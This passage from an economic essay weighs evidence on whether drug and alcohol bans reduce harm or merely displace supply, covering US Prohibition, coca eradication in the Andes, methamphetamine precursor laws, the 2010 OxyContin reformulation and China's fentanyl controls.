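| Miron and Zwiebel, first years | 70% | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Miron and Zwiebel, later years | 30–40% | 0.6–0.7 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Warburton, 1927–30 | 20% | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Dills and Miron, converted from cirrhosis | 14–50% | 0.5–0.86 | 1.2–2.0 |

Before-and-after comparisons may understate d because drinking was already declining before the ban. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, allowed that Prohibition might have slightly increased consumption, which would put d above 1. I would not rely on that possibility because the cirrhosis models disagree so widely. A d of 0.6 to 0.8 by the late 1920s is consistent with most of this evidence.

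### How the illegal supply grew

The recovery took years, whereas the banned Reddit forums had replacements almost at once. Bootleggers had to find stills, routes and customers. *Are underground markets really more violent?* (Owens, 2009) cites figures showing that Canadian whiskey officially cleared for export to the United States rose from 665,000 gallons in 1925 to 1.2 million in 1928. A federal commission wrote in its report on *Enforcement* that whenever agents closed one crossing on the river border near Detroit, smugglers moved to another and more than made up the loss. The commission thought the situation changed greatly in July 1930, when Canada stopped clearing liquor for direct export to the United States.

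Prices are harder to interpret. The conventional view is that alcohol cost several times as much under Prohibition. Dills and Miron observe that if prices had risen by 500 percent and drinkers had responded as they do in many modern studies, cirrhosis should have almost disappeared. Cirrhosis may have persisted because heavy drinkers hardly respond to price, or because prices rose less than people thought. The usual figures ignore general inflation of about 75 percent, and some drinks cost less than before the ban. Bootleggers paid no alcohol taxes and followed no regulations, which offset some of the cost of hiding. In the earlier formula, the first explanation is a low demand elasticity and the second is a high supply elasticity, and either one raises d.

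### Beer, whiskey and the iron law

The "iron law of prohibition", named by Richard Cowan, holds that stricter enforcement makes a banned substance more potent, mostly because stronger forms take up less space for the same amount of the drug. Beer is roughly 5 percent alcohol and whiskey perhaps 45 percent, so a truckload of whiskey carries nine times as much alcohol. If hiding a gallon of either drink costs a smuggler $1, concealment adds $20 to the cost of each gallon of pure alcohol sold as beer, but only $2.20 if it is sold as whiskey. Writers on drug policy use similar reasoning to explain why fentanyl replaced heroin.

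Mark Thornton made the case for the law in a 1991 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Before Prohibition, Americans spent about equally on beer and spirits. Thornton reports that during Prohibition they bought almost nothing but spirits and fortified wine, apart from beer made at home or from near beer. In figures collected by the economist Irving Fisher, who supported Prohibition, the price of beer rose by more than 700 percent and that of spirits by 270 percent, so beer roughly doubled in price relative to spirits, as the law predicts.

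*A test of prohibition's effect on alcohol production and consumption* (Edwards and Howe, 2015) uses crop records as a separate check, comparing neighbouring counties in states with different prohibition laws. State bans reduced barley production, and tentative evidence suggests they increased corn production. Brewers mainly use barley and American whiskey makers mainly use corn, so this pattern is consistent with a move from beer to spirits.

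Thornton's comparison of Prohibition with the years around it is good evidence that a ban favours concentrated drinks. It is much weaker evidence for the law as Cowan stated it, which concerns how strictly a ban is enforced. The Bureau of Prohibition's annual budget tripled during the 1920s, from $4.4 million to $13.4 million. Testing the law properly would mean checking whether drinks grew stronger as the budget grew, or whether they were stronger in closely policed cities than in lax ones.

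Stronger liquor is also not necessarily more harmful, because a drinker can pour less or dilute it. Fisher passed on a claim that bootleg liquor was so strong and poisonous that a tenth as much would make someone equally drunk. Concentration cannot explain a tenfold difference, because even pure alcohol is only a little over twice as strong as ordinary whiskey, assuming the whiskey is 45 percent alcohol.

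Because drinkers moved to spirits, d depends on whether one measures volume or alcohol content. Edwards and Howe calculate that state bans cut alcohol production by at least 18 gallons per adult a year. If that was 5 percent beer and drinkers replaced it with two gallons of whiskey, which contain as much alcohol, displacement would be 11 percent by volume but complete by alcohol content. A shift like this may help explain why Dills and Miron found that state bans had almost no effect on cirrhosis, although many of those bans also let residents import liquor for their own use.

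### Poisoned alcohol

The stronger evidence for a high hazard ratio, k, comes from poisoning. Federal law exempted industrial alcohol from the liquor tax if manufacturers "denatured" it by adding poisons. Bootleggers redistilled it to make it drinkable. In the mid-1920s the government responded by requiring much more methanol, or wood alcohol, which is nearly impossible to remove by redistilling. A government decision, rather than bootleggers' carelessness, therefore caused part of the danger of the replacement supply.

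Estimates of the death toll vary widely. Thornton quotes a historian's count of 1,064 deaths from poisoned liquor in 1920 and 4,154 in 1925. Jacks and colleagues found estimates from 1,600 to 11,700 a year, with little explanation of the methods behind them, so they compared cities that legalised liquor sales at different times after 1933 with cities that stayed dry. Deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6 percent in the cities that legalised sales, relative to the dry cities, or about 3,277 fewer deaths a year across the country's cities.

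Jacks and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to safer alcohol. However, the category of deaths that fell also includes those from lightning and venomous animals, and they had no separate national figures for poisoning. Ohio records show that one class of acute poisonings fell by 30 percent after repeal, while deaths from all causes fell by 17 percent. But the whole state legalised alcohol in 1934, so it had no dry cities for comparison.

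Still, the number is large compared with the cirrhosis deaths that Prohibition may have prevented. If Prohibition cut cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 percent, it prevented roughly 1,000 to 2,000 a year in a country of about 115 million people. Counting only those two causes of death, Prohibition probably caused more deaths than it prevented.

### What happened after repeal

That balance leaves out infants. Repeal ended the federal ban in December 1933, but states could stay dry, and many let counties or cities decide by vote. By 1935, 2,120 counties allowed some alcohol sales and 991 did not. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021) uses these differences to estimate that infant mortality rose by 4.0 percent in counties that went wet and by 4.7 percent in neighbouring counties that stayed dry. This amounts to 26,960 additional deaths over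 the period studied, or about 4,500 a year.

Drinking during pregnancy is a plausible cause. In *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues followed people born in the 1930s and found that those born in wet states had 3.3 percent higher mortality between 1990 and 2004. Neither paper had data on how much any mother drank.

The result for dry neighbours is especially relevant to a restriction that covers one country. In 1935 Arkansas made all its counties wet by default, so alcohol became legal in Texarkana, Arkansas, while its twin city across the Texas line stayed dry. Residents of the dry side could buy alcohol by crossing the street or driving a few miles. Infant deaths rose by similar amounts in wet counties and their dry neighbours. If infant deaths track drinking, this suggests that a local ban did little to reduce drinking once a legal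 seller opened nearby, so d was probably close to 1 for those dry counties.

Jacks and colleagues conclude that repeal was probably bad for public health on balance, because the additional infant deaths outnumbered the accidental deaths avoided. The margin is less secure than it looks because their infant figure covers counties across the country, while their accident figure covers only cities of more than 10,000 people, which held just under half the population. The two totals would be equal if repeal also prevented accidental deaths in smaller towns and the countryside at about a third of the city rate. The rate there could well have been lower, since rural drinkers may have had less contact with denatured industrial alcohol. Any later deaths from heavier drinking would also count against repeal.

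### The dispute over homicide

Thornton also blames Prohibition for a rise in the national homicide rate from about 6 per 100,000 people before the ban to nearly 10 in 1933, followed by a decline after repeal. But the early figures are misleading because national death statistics covered only ten states in 1900 and added others over the next three decades, some with high murder rates. Owens reports that this accounts for almost all of the apparent increase, and that a corrected series shows no dramatic crime wave.

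Owens then compared homicide rates across states that banned alcohol at different times and found no net increase from prohibition. The study also found weak evidence that outright bans reduced murders, perhaps because fewer people were drunk. Urbanisation and immigration explained more of the trend in homicides than prohibition did. But bans were associated with more homicides in places where more voters had opposed them, which is consistent with a larger illegal market producing more violence. The reduction in drunkenness and the violence from the illegal market may have roughly cancelled each other out.

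Evidence from repeal does not settle whether Prohibition increased crime. In the first version of the urban mortality paper, Jacks and colleagues linked repeal to a 14.7 percent fall in homicide. In the 2023 revision, their main analysis found no clear effect, although a smaller sample of larger cities still pointed to a temporary fall of about 15 percent. Blocker (2006) argues in *Did Prohibition Really Work?* that Prohibition did not create organised crime, because gangs survived repeal. But their survival is equally consistent with Prohibition having made them rich enough to last.

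### Less drinking, more harm per drink

With d at 0.6 to 0.8, illegal alcohol had to be between 1.25 and 1.7 times as harmful as legal alcohol to cancel the benefit of reduced drinking. This ratio, k, varied by type of harm. It was very high for poisoning, because legal drink had seldom contained methanol. For liver disease, there is no obvious reason why a given amount of alcohol should have been much more harmful than before. Across all deaths, d × k was probably below 1, but not by a wide margin.

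A ban can reduce total harm even if it makes each drink more dangerous. Suppose people have 100 drinks before the ban, each doing one unit of harm, and 65 afterwards, each doing 1.3 units. Total harm falls from 100 units to 84.5.

Harm per drink can also rise because of who stops drinking. Fisher argued in *The stock market crash* that the poor could no longer afford whiskey at $2.50 a pint, while the rich kept buying it. If light drinkers gave up more readily than heavy ones, k would have risen without any added harm, as with the banned forums, although methanol did add harm.

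## Coca eradication and cocaine trafficking routes

During Prohibition, when agents closed one crossing near Detroit, smugglers used another. Writers on drug policy call this pattern the balloon effect, because squeezing one part of a balloon makes another part bulge. They apply the term mostly to cocaine, which traffickers make from the leaves of the coca bush. Nearly all coca grows in Peru, Bolivia and Colombia.

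The image implies that pressure makes growers and traffickers go elsewhere and that the total amount of drugs stays the same. People often offer evidence of movement as proof that the total has not changed, but the total can fall if some traffickers take a detour while others give up.

### Where coca has grown since 1995

UN estimates give these areas of coca, in thousands of hectares:

| Year | Colombia | Peru and Bolivia | Total |
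|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 51 | 164 | 215 |
| 2000 | 163 | 58 | 221 |
| 2005 | 86 | 74 | 160 |
| 2014 | 69 | 63 | 132 |
| 2024 | 261 | 124 | 385 |

The balloon image fits the period from 1995 to 2000 very well. Peru and Bolivia lost about 106,000 hectares of coca and Colombia gained about 112,000, which would put the displacement share, d, slightly above 1. This figure is rough because Colombia's estimates before 1999 came from a different survey, and the calculation assumes that enforcement caused the whole change.

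Enforcement certainly caused some of the displacement. In 1994 tighter border controls cut off the coca that Colombia had been importing from its neighbours. Reyes (2011), in *Estimating the Causal Effect of Forced Eradication on Coca Cultivation*, summarises a study by Angrist and Kugler, who found that self-employment income and violent deaths then rose in Colombia's traditional coca regions. Income probably rose because farmers were growing more coca.

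The image fits badly after 2000. Colombia and the United States had just launched Plan Colombia, a campaign that relied heavily on spraying coca with herbicide from the air. Colombia's coca area fell by 77,000 hectares in five years, while Peru and Bolivia added only 16,000. On the UN's figures, the three countries' combined area fell by 28 percent, which contradicts an older claim, repeated by Dell (2015) in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, that coca moved back to Peru and Bolivia in these years and left the total unchanged.

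A smaller coca-growing area doesn't necessarily mean less cocaine. *The economics of the war on illegal drug production and trafficking* (Mejia and Restrepo, 2016) reports that coca fields became more productive in response to eradication, and that Plan Colombia had no apparent effect on consumer markets. If growers get more leaf from each hectare, counting hectares understates d.

Since 2014 coca has spread in all three countries. *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture*, a report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, puts cocaine output in 2024 at 4,100 tons, more than four times the 2014 level. Displacement among the three countries cannot explain growth in their combined total. Colombia ended aerial spraying in 2015, which may have encouraged planting. *The Rise and Persistence of Illegal Crops* (2020) points to another cause, a government announcement in May 2014 that led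 growers to expect payments for giving up coca. Farmers who wanted the money had a reason to plant coca first, and the government eventually paid.

Coca cultivation can also move within a country. Colombia's total rose by 3.5 percent in 2024, to 261,386 hectares (Murcia and Medina Ariza, 2026, *Por cada hectárea de cebolla cabezona, hay 25,19 sembradas de hoja*). The Pacific region gained about 14,500 hectares (Murcia, 2026, *Cultivos de hoja de coca alcanzaron 261.000 hectáreas*), so the rest of the country must have lost about 5,700. Even if all of those had moved to the Pacific region, they would explain only 40 percent of its growth. The figures are open to argument, since the Colombian government accepted the 3.5 percent increase only after a year of disputes over methodology (Parada Lugo, 2026, *Colombian government reconciles with the UN, publishes 2024 report on illicit crops*).

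### Why growers can replace a lost field

The usual economic explanation is that eradication in one area reduces the supply of coca leaf, which raises the price and leads farmers elsewhere to plant more. The UN Development Programme's office in Colombia added that starting a field costs little, because few people hold clear title to the land where coca grows. Reyes cites estimates that coca earns about twice the expected profit of the best legal crop. A sprayed bush can recover in six to eight months, so even farmers who stay put can soon harvest again.

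The price of coca leaf hardly affects what drug users pay. Suppose traffickers pay $1,000 for the leaf in a kilogram of cocaine that sells on American streets for $125,000. If eradication doubled the leaf price and traffickers passed on the whole increase, the street price would rise by 0.8 percent. Dell cites a demand elasticity of about 0.5, which implies that users would buy 0.4 percent less. Farmers would get twice as much for their crop. In the formula for d, supply is very elastic and demand hardly falls to offset it.

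### Did spraying reduce coca?

Governments spray where there is a lot of coca, so a simple correlation makes spraying look as if it increases cultivation. Reyes tried to get around this problem using the range of police helicopters. Armed groups shot at the spray planes, which helicopters could escort only within 80 miles of a base. In 257 municipalities between 2001 and 2006, the police sprayed an average of 669 hectares a year inside that range and 176 outside it. Using distance to predict how much spraying each municipality received, Reyes estimated that 1 percent more spraying increased the area of coca by 0.71 to 0.92 percent. Farmers who expected to lose part of their crop probably planted more land to deliver the same amount of leaf. If so, the supply of leaf stayed about the same even though the planted area grew.

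The method works only if the location of the bases had nothing to do with coca. Reyes argues that the police chose existing airports, and his result held when he left out the areas around three bases that had needed building work. Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo (2014), in *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets*, still find the assumption hard to justify. The raw averages are also weak evidence, since municipalities inside the helicopters' range had an average of 398 hectares of coca and those outside had 320, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

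Mejía and colleagues instead used a diplomatic dispute. Ecuador complained that herbicide was harming people and crops on its side of the border, and in 2006 Colombia agreed to stop spraying within 10 kilometres of it. Spraying there resumed in 2007 and stopped for good in 2008. The researchers compared one-kilometre squares on either side of the 10-kilometre line. In the published version of *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets*, each extra hectare sprayed reduced coca by 0.022 to 0.03 hectares, so planes had to spray 33 to 45 hectares to eliminate one hectare of coca.

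Some growers coated their bushes with molasses to keep the herbicide off the leaves, and others cut the stems within hours of spraying so that the plants would grow back. Some moved their crops, and if any moved them into the unsprayed strip, the comparison exaggerates how much coca the spraying eliminated.

The border study is more convincing than Reyes's because it compares neighbouring squares of land, which are more alike than municipalities near an airport and those far from one. It suggests that spraying reduced coca slightly. The United States paid about $750 per hectare sprayed, and Colombia spent another $2.20 for each American dollar, mostly on protecting the crews. At the published rates, removing one hectare of coca for a year cost between $80,000 and $109,000.

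### Seizing cocaine further along the chain

Governments can also wait until the leaf has become cocaine, then raid laboratories and seize shipments. Using a model of both approaches, Mejia and Restrepo estimate that reducing American retail supply by one kilogram costs the United States $940,000 through eradication in Colombia and $175,000 through interdiction there. An earlier version of *The economics of the war on illegal drug production and trafficking* put these costs at about $1.6 million and $267,000. The amounts depend on the model's assumptions, but eradication cost five to six times as much as interdiction in both versions. Either method costs more than the $100,000 to $150,000 that a pure kilogram sells for on American streets.

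Interdiction works better than eradication because finished cocaine is harder to replace than a field of coca. Replacing a kilogram seized after it leaves Colombia means paying again for the leaf, chemicals, processing and protection. Eradication destroys only the coca crop, which is the cheapest input.

Colombia shifted its emphasis from eradication to interdiction in 2006. *Scarcity without Leviathan*, a Cato Institute research brief by the economists Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo, reports that annual seizures rose from 127 tons in 2006 to 203 in 2009, while the supply of Colombian cocaine fell from 522 tons to 200. The price per pure gram in small American purchases rose from about $135 to $185. The economists attribute the scarcity to interdiction, but seizures rose by only 76 tons while supply fell by 322, so most of the fall must have come from lower production, which raids on laboratories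 may partly explain.

Scarcity increased violence in Mexico, where cartels buy the cocaine and smuggle it into the United States. Because demand is inelastic, users spend more when supply falls. If the price rises by 10 percent and they buy 5 percent less, total spending rises by 4.5 percent, which gives the cartels more money to fight over. The three economists compared monthly seizures in Colombia with monthly homicides in Mexico from December 2006 to December 2010. A 1 percent increase in seizures raised Mexico's homicide rate by 0.06 to 0.09 percent, and by 0.12 to 0.16 percent in the 20 percent of municipalities closest to the American border. Among municipalities with cartels, violence rose only in those with at least two.

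They estimate that the fall in Colombian supply accounts for 10 to 14 percent of the increase in Mexico's homicide rate between 2006 and 2009. Other causes explain most of the increase, but this is a large effect for a policy in another country. In terms of the hazard ratio, k, less cocaine got through, but each kilogram that did caused more killing. Castillo and Kronick (2020), in *The Logic of Violence in Drug War*, add that killing cartel leaders makes their successors short-sighted, which also leads to fighting. They conclude that a government can reduce violence without increasing supply only by targeting the most violent traffickers.

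Measures late in the supply chain don't always cut supply by much either. Kuziemko and Levitt, cited by Dell, found that a fifteenfold increase in American imprisonment for drug offences between 1980 and 2000 raised cocaine prices by only 5 to 15 percent. In Europe, police have stepped up seizures at the main ports, and smugglers have started dropping cargo at sea for speedboats to collect. The Cato Institute cites EU figures showing that street prices fell by 18 percent between 2014 and 2024 while the cocaine became 44 percent purer. Together, these figures imply that the price of a pure gram fell by about 43 percent.

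### How crackdowns moved trafficking in Mexico

Dell's study gives the best evidence that traffickers change routes. From late 2006, Mexico's National Action Party (PAN) led a campaign against drug trafficking, which its mayors tended to support. Towns that elect PAN mayors by a landslide may differ from other towns in many ways, so Dell compared towns where the party narrowly won with towns where it narrowly lost.

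Dell modeled Mexico's roads as a network to predict where traffickers would go. In her model, each producing municipality sends drugs by the shortest route to the American border or a port. When a PAN mayor takes office after a narrow victory, the model closes that municipality to drug traffic and reroutes the drugs through other municipalities. Dell then checked whether police seized more drugs in those municipalities.

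When a town acquired a predicted route, the value of drugs seized there rose by about 18 percent. The predicted routes were for marijuana, heroin and methamphetamine made in Mexico, because cocaine arrives along the coast at places that are harder to predict. If the police in those towns had just become more active, they should have seized more cocaine as well, but cocaine seizures hardly changed. When Dell included elections up to 2010, the results were similar, though the rise in value was no longer statistically significant.

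The chance of a drug-related killing in a given month rose from 4.8 to 6.2 percent in towns that acquired a trafficking route. The effect was far larger in the towns with the crackdowns, where a PAN victory led to 27 to 33 additional drug-related homicides per 100,000 people a year. Dell estimates that this direct effect was about 30 times as large as the spillover to other towns, although the model probably misses some of the spillover. A study that looked only for displacement to other places would therefore have missed most of the harm. More than 85 percent of drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing each other, apparently because crackdowns weakened the group in control and rivals tried to take its territory.

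None of this gives a value for d. Dell could not estimate what share of the drugs was rerouted and what share was never shipped, because nobody knows how much each road carried before the crackdowns or how the chance of seizure changed. Dell thinks a large, lasting fall in supply is unlikely, and notes that Mexican heroin's share of the American market grew during the crackdown. This judgement is reasonable, but the route model doesn't test it.

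Criminal groups can also expand into a new area without leaving the old one. According to InSight Crime, a news site on organised crime, the drug-policy researcher Peter Reuter thinks the Mexican crackdown only partly displaced trafficking to Central America. Mexico remained the main route for cocaine entering the United States.

### Containment, and the case against the balloon

Windle and Farrell (2012), in *Popping the Balloon Effect*, object that the balloon metaphor assumes full displacement. Squeezing a balloon moves the air without removing any, so reasoning from the metaphor presupposes that enforcement achieves nothing. They argue that traffickers already use the places and routes that suit them best, so forcing them to move means longer journeys, new contacts and delays, and some will give up. They also expect some diffusion of benefits, as when farmers stop growing coca after the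 police destroy a neighbour's crop.

The argument that displacement is usually partial relies heavily on Guerette and Bowers's review of crime prevention. But eradicating coca can raise its price and make growing it elsewhere more profitable, and preventing a burglary doesn't reliably have that effect on other burglaries. The Andean figures after 2000 are better evidence for the argument, though there are doubts about the yields.

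Windle and Farrell's main proposal is a containment hypothesis. World trade has grown, farming has improved and borders have opened, all of which help traffickers. The drug trade might therefore have grown much more without enforcement, so its growth doesn't prove that enforcement failed. The logic is sound, but they accept that nobody can know how large the trade would have been without enforcement, which makes it equally hard to show that enforcement contained it.

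The border study estimated that each hectare sprayed removed 0.022 to 0.03 hectares of coca. Colombia sprayed about 128,000 hectares a year on average, which at that rate would have reduced the coca area by roughly 2,800 to 3,800 hectares. Colombia's coca area grew by some 192,000 hectares between 2014 and 2024, so on this estimate the end of spraying explains very little of the growth. The calculation could understate the effect of spraying, because a result from one border strip may not capture how a national campaign deters people from starting to grow coca.

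Opium gives the critics a stronger example. UNODC's *Illicit crop cultivation* estimates that opium poppy covered 113,800 hectares worldwide in 2025, 63 percent less than in 2022, the last year before Afghanistan's ban took effect. If cultivation had fully moved to other countries, the world total would not have fallen. Poppy is an annual crop, so farmers elsewhere have had time to respond, although traders' stocks of opium may have eased the shortage and delayed new planting.

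## Methamphetamine ingredients, reformulated OxyContin and fentanyl

Spraying coca had little effect on the cocaine trade, partly because the leaf is cheap to replace. Methamphetamine depends on ingredients that only large factories can make, so a government that monitors those factories might prevent the drug from being made. The United States has tried this repeatedly, with one large but brief success.

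### The 1995 shutdown

In mid-1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that had been supplying ingredients to methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, treatment admissions by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 percent. Felony methamphetamine arrests also fell by 50 percent, but the study found no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

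The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests took up to eighteen months to return to near their original levels. The displacement share, d, therefore started low and rose towards 1 as producers found other sources.

If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then recovered at a steady rate over eighteen months, the shutdown still prevented as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. The true number may be higher, because use had been rising before the shutdown and might have kept rising without it. When replacement is slow, a restriction can reduce total harm even if the lost supply is eventually replaced in full, provided the new supply is no more dangerous than the old.

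The DEA could not easily do the same with other drugs. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia's explanation that the market for methamphetamine ingredients was highly concentrated. They doubted that the same approach would work for cocaine or heroin, whose sources are more scattered.

### Cold medicines and the move to Mexico

Congress began to regulate methamphetamine ingredients in 1988, but only as bulk powder. It added some tablets in 1993 and tightened the limits in 1996 and 2000, each time exempting medicines sold in blister packs. After each change, producers switched to whatever remained unregulated, and by the early 2000s many small American laboratories relied on ordinary cold medicines.

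Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of these medicines. Most limited how much a customer could buy, made shops keep the packets out of reach and asked buyers for identification. A federal law then covered the remaining states. *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2014) used the different starting dates to estimate the effect. It compared states that already had restrictions with states that did not, month by month, adjusting for each state's usual level and trend and for nationwide changes.

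Police discovered 36 percent fewer laboratories, a drop of about five a month in the average state. Most of these laboratories were small, and Dobkin and colleagues estimate that production capacity within a state fell by about 26 percent. Yet methamphetamine cost no more than before and was, if anything, slightly purer. Positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients did not change significantly, nor did drug arrests. Several national pharmacy chains had planned to restrict sales everywhere from August 2005, which could have hidden an effect by making all the states alike. But the results were similar when the researchers looked only at the 22 states that had acted earlier.

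The most likely explanation is that large Mexican laboratories made up the difference. By one official estimate, the share of methamphetamine in the United States that came from large laboratories, most of them in Mexico, fell from 80 percent to 65 percent just before the state laws and then returned to 80 percent. Between 2004 and 2006, the amount of methamphetamine seized at the south-western border rose by 19 percent, and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35 percent.

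The stable price is better evidence of full replacement (d = 1) than the workplace drug tests are, because a lasting shortage should have raised the price. The DEA's seizure data suggest that domestic laboratories supplied 35 to 47 percent of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004, depending on whether one counts the largest laboratories. If the laws removed 26 percent of domestic production, they removed 9 to 12 percent of the national supply. The estimated change in positive workplace tests was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error was nearly 10 percent either way, so half of the lost supply could have gone unreplaced without a detectable change in the tests. The tests also measure how many people use the drug rather than how much they take, and someone who takes half as much still tests positive for nearly as long.

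The move to Mexico reduced some harms in the United States. Small laboratories can catch fire, and they leave toxic waste in homes and on farmland. Dobkin and colleagues count the closure of these laboratories as a success in itself. The hazard ratio, k, was well below 1 for an American town that lost its laboratories. It was higher for the two countries combined, because Mexican laboratories also produce waste and the trade gave Mexican traffickers more business.

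The effect on crime is less certain. *Drugs and Crime in the US* (D'Este, 2015), a preliminary paper using county data, found that the same restrictions cut property and violent crime by 8 to 16 percent. This is surprising because the 1995 shutdown reduced methamphetamine use far more but had no clear effect on either kind of crime. The two results could both be right if laboratories, rather than users, attracted crime, but one preliminary paper is not enough to establish that.

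According to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access* (2013), the number of methamphetamine laboratory incidents fell steeply in the mid-2000s and then began to climb, partly because people were each buying the legal limit of pseudoephedrine and pooling it. A few states responded by requiring a prescription for the drug. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found that this rule had no effect on methamphetamine prices. They concluded that it can reduce the number of small laboratories, but that methamphetamine use is unlikely to change much because production may move out of state.

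Mexico also restricted imports of the ingredients. Reason's *Congress Restricted Access to Allergy Pills* reports that, according to an official U.S. drug assessment, the cartels could still easily get around the rules, and methamphetamine was at its purest and cheapest since 2005.

### OxyContin becomes harder to misuse

In the methamphetamine cases, other producers supplied the same drug. The reformulation of OxyContin shows what can happen when nobody else can supply the product and users must choose between a different drug and none.

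OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over twelve hours. Purdue Pharma introduced it in 1996, and people who misused it crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced the original pill with one that was much harder to crush. Survey reports of OxyContin misuse fell by about 40 percent over the next four years. The rate of deaths involving heroin, which had barely changed for a decade, rose from 1.0 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014.

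Those two trends could have had separate causes. States were also monitoring prescriptions more closely at the time, and Florida was closing "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone. Alpert, Powell and Pacula reasoned in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018) that if the new pill had caused the rise in heroin deaths, deaths should have risen most in states where the old pill had been most popular. Before 2010, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a given year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island.

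The comparison depends on the assumption that heroin deaths in the two kinds of state would have followed the same path if Purdue had kept the old pill. The paths were similar until 2010, when the correlation between a state's OxyContin misuse and its heroin deaths was only 0.02, and they diverged almost immediately afterward. For each additional percentage point of misuse a state had before the change, its misuse rate fell by 0.8 points more and its annual heroin deaths rose by 2.5 per 100,000 more by 2013. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives 3.1 additional heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each point by which misuse fell. In a state of 10 million people, that means about 310 additional heroin deaths a year if 100,000 people stopped misusing OxyContin.

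Alpert and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise in heroin deaths. If broader opioid policies were responsible, the misuse of painkillers in general should have predicted the rise, but it did not. Leaving out Florida made little difference to the results. Heroin prices fell nationally, but changes in a state's heroin price were unrelated to how popular OxyContin had been there. Cocaine deaths, which the reformulation should not have affected, showed little sign of the same pattern.

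They estimate that the new pill caused up to 80 percent of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The death rate rose by 101 percent, and they predict that it would have risen by only 21 percent without the new pill. The 21 percent is a prediction for an imaginary state where nobody had misused OxyContin. No real state came close to that, so the 80 percent estimate is less certain than the finding that heroin deaths rose more where misuse had been common.

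Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, examined when trends in oxycodone prescriptions and heroin deaths changed. They fitted one trend before and another after each possible turning point from 2009 to 2011, then picked the date at which the trends differed most clearly. That date was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions, the month OxyContin was reformulated, and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids that the DEA tracks showed a significant downturn in the same quarter. The full Florida reforms took effect only in October 2011, too late to have started the rise in heroin deaths, although Evans and colleagues allow that the reforms could explain up to a quarter of it in the states whose residents had used the pill mills.

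### How many deaths the new pill prevented

Both teams looked for a fall in total overdose deaths and found none. Evans and colleagues concluded that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented. This slightly overstates their results, because they detected no change in the national trend for the two combined but might have missed a modest change in either direction. Alpert and colleagues' estimates for all overdoses were also imprecise, though most pointed to a small increase. They also found some evidence that deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl had risen.

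The effect of the reformulation varied by state, which the national result does not show. Evans and colleagues grouped states by how much oxycodone they received and how many heroin deaths they had before 2010, using heroin deaths as a sign of how easy heroin was to find. In states with a lot of oxycodone and little heroin, combined deaths grew more slowly after the reformulation. In states with a lot of both, the growth in combined deaths did not slow and may have sped up. Whether the reformulation saved lives depended on how easily people could find heroin, the nearest substitute.

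Heroin deaths can offset all the painkiller deaths that a restriction prevents, even if most people who give up the pills do not switch to heroin. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15 percent of people who misuse prescription painkillers die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.5 percent of people who use heroin. At those rates, k is about 3.3 and the break-even displacement share is 0.3. If three in ten people who gave up the pills moved to heroin, the expected heroin deaths among those three would equal the painkiller deaths prevented among all ten. In a survey of people in treatment for OxyContin misuse, which both teams cite, about 23 percent said they had switched to heroin. People in treatment are not typical, and surveys miss many heroin users, which would make the estimated heroin death rate too high. But the figures show how a restriction could reduce the number of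 people misusing opioids without reducing the number who died. Evans and colleagues think this restriction did reduce the number misusing opioids.

This is the clearest case so far of k cancelling the benefit of a restriction. The new pill might save lives later, if fewer people start misusing painkillers and so fewer move on to heroin. Evans and colleagues estimate that this would save only about 120 lives a year in the long run. They also warn that the transition could last a decade, because heroin users who die of an overdose have on average been using it for five to ten years. Their calculation also uses death rates for heroin that contained little fentanyl. From 2013 dealers increasingly mixed in fentanyl, which is about 50 times as strong, so people who had switched from pills soon faced a greater danger than these studies measured.

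### China's fentanyl controls

Until 2019, Chinese sellers shipped much of America's illegal fentanyl directly to buyers, often by post. They could evade the law by offering variants that the government had not yet listed. In May 2019, China began controlling all fentanyl-type drugs as a class. Direct shipments dwindled, and Mexican trafficking groups became the main producers, using ingredients bought largely from China. These groups had begun making fentanyl before the Chinese rule, so the rule sped up a shift that was already under way.

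There is no good estimate of d for the 2019 rule, but any shortage it caused was short-lived, and American deaths from synthetic opioids kept rising, to a peak of 76,000 in 2023. The annual rate of fentanyl deaths then fell suddenly, and by the end of 2024 it was down by more than a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov et al., *Science*, January 2026) argues that a major disruption to the trade, possibly caused by Chinese government actions, reduced deaths from mid- or late 2023.

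The researchers combined government data from the United States and Canada with Reddit posts about shortages. The DEA's figures showed that the purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25 percent in 2023 to 11 percent by the end of 2024. Canada is a useful comparison because its drug policies are very different. A shortage of ingredients would affect both countries, whereas a new American treatment programme would not. In *Study*, a University of Maryland article about the research, Driscoll (2026) quotes team member Jonathan Caulkins on how closely the two countries' epidemics had matched, first as deaths rose and then as they fell.

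### The dispute over the supply shock

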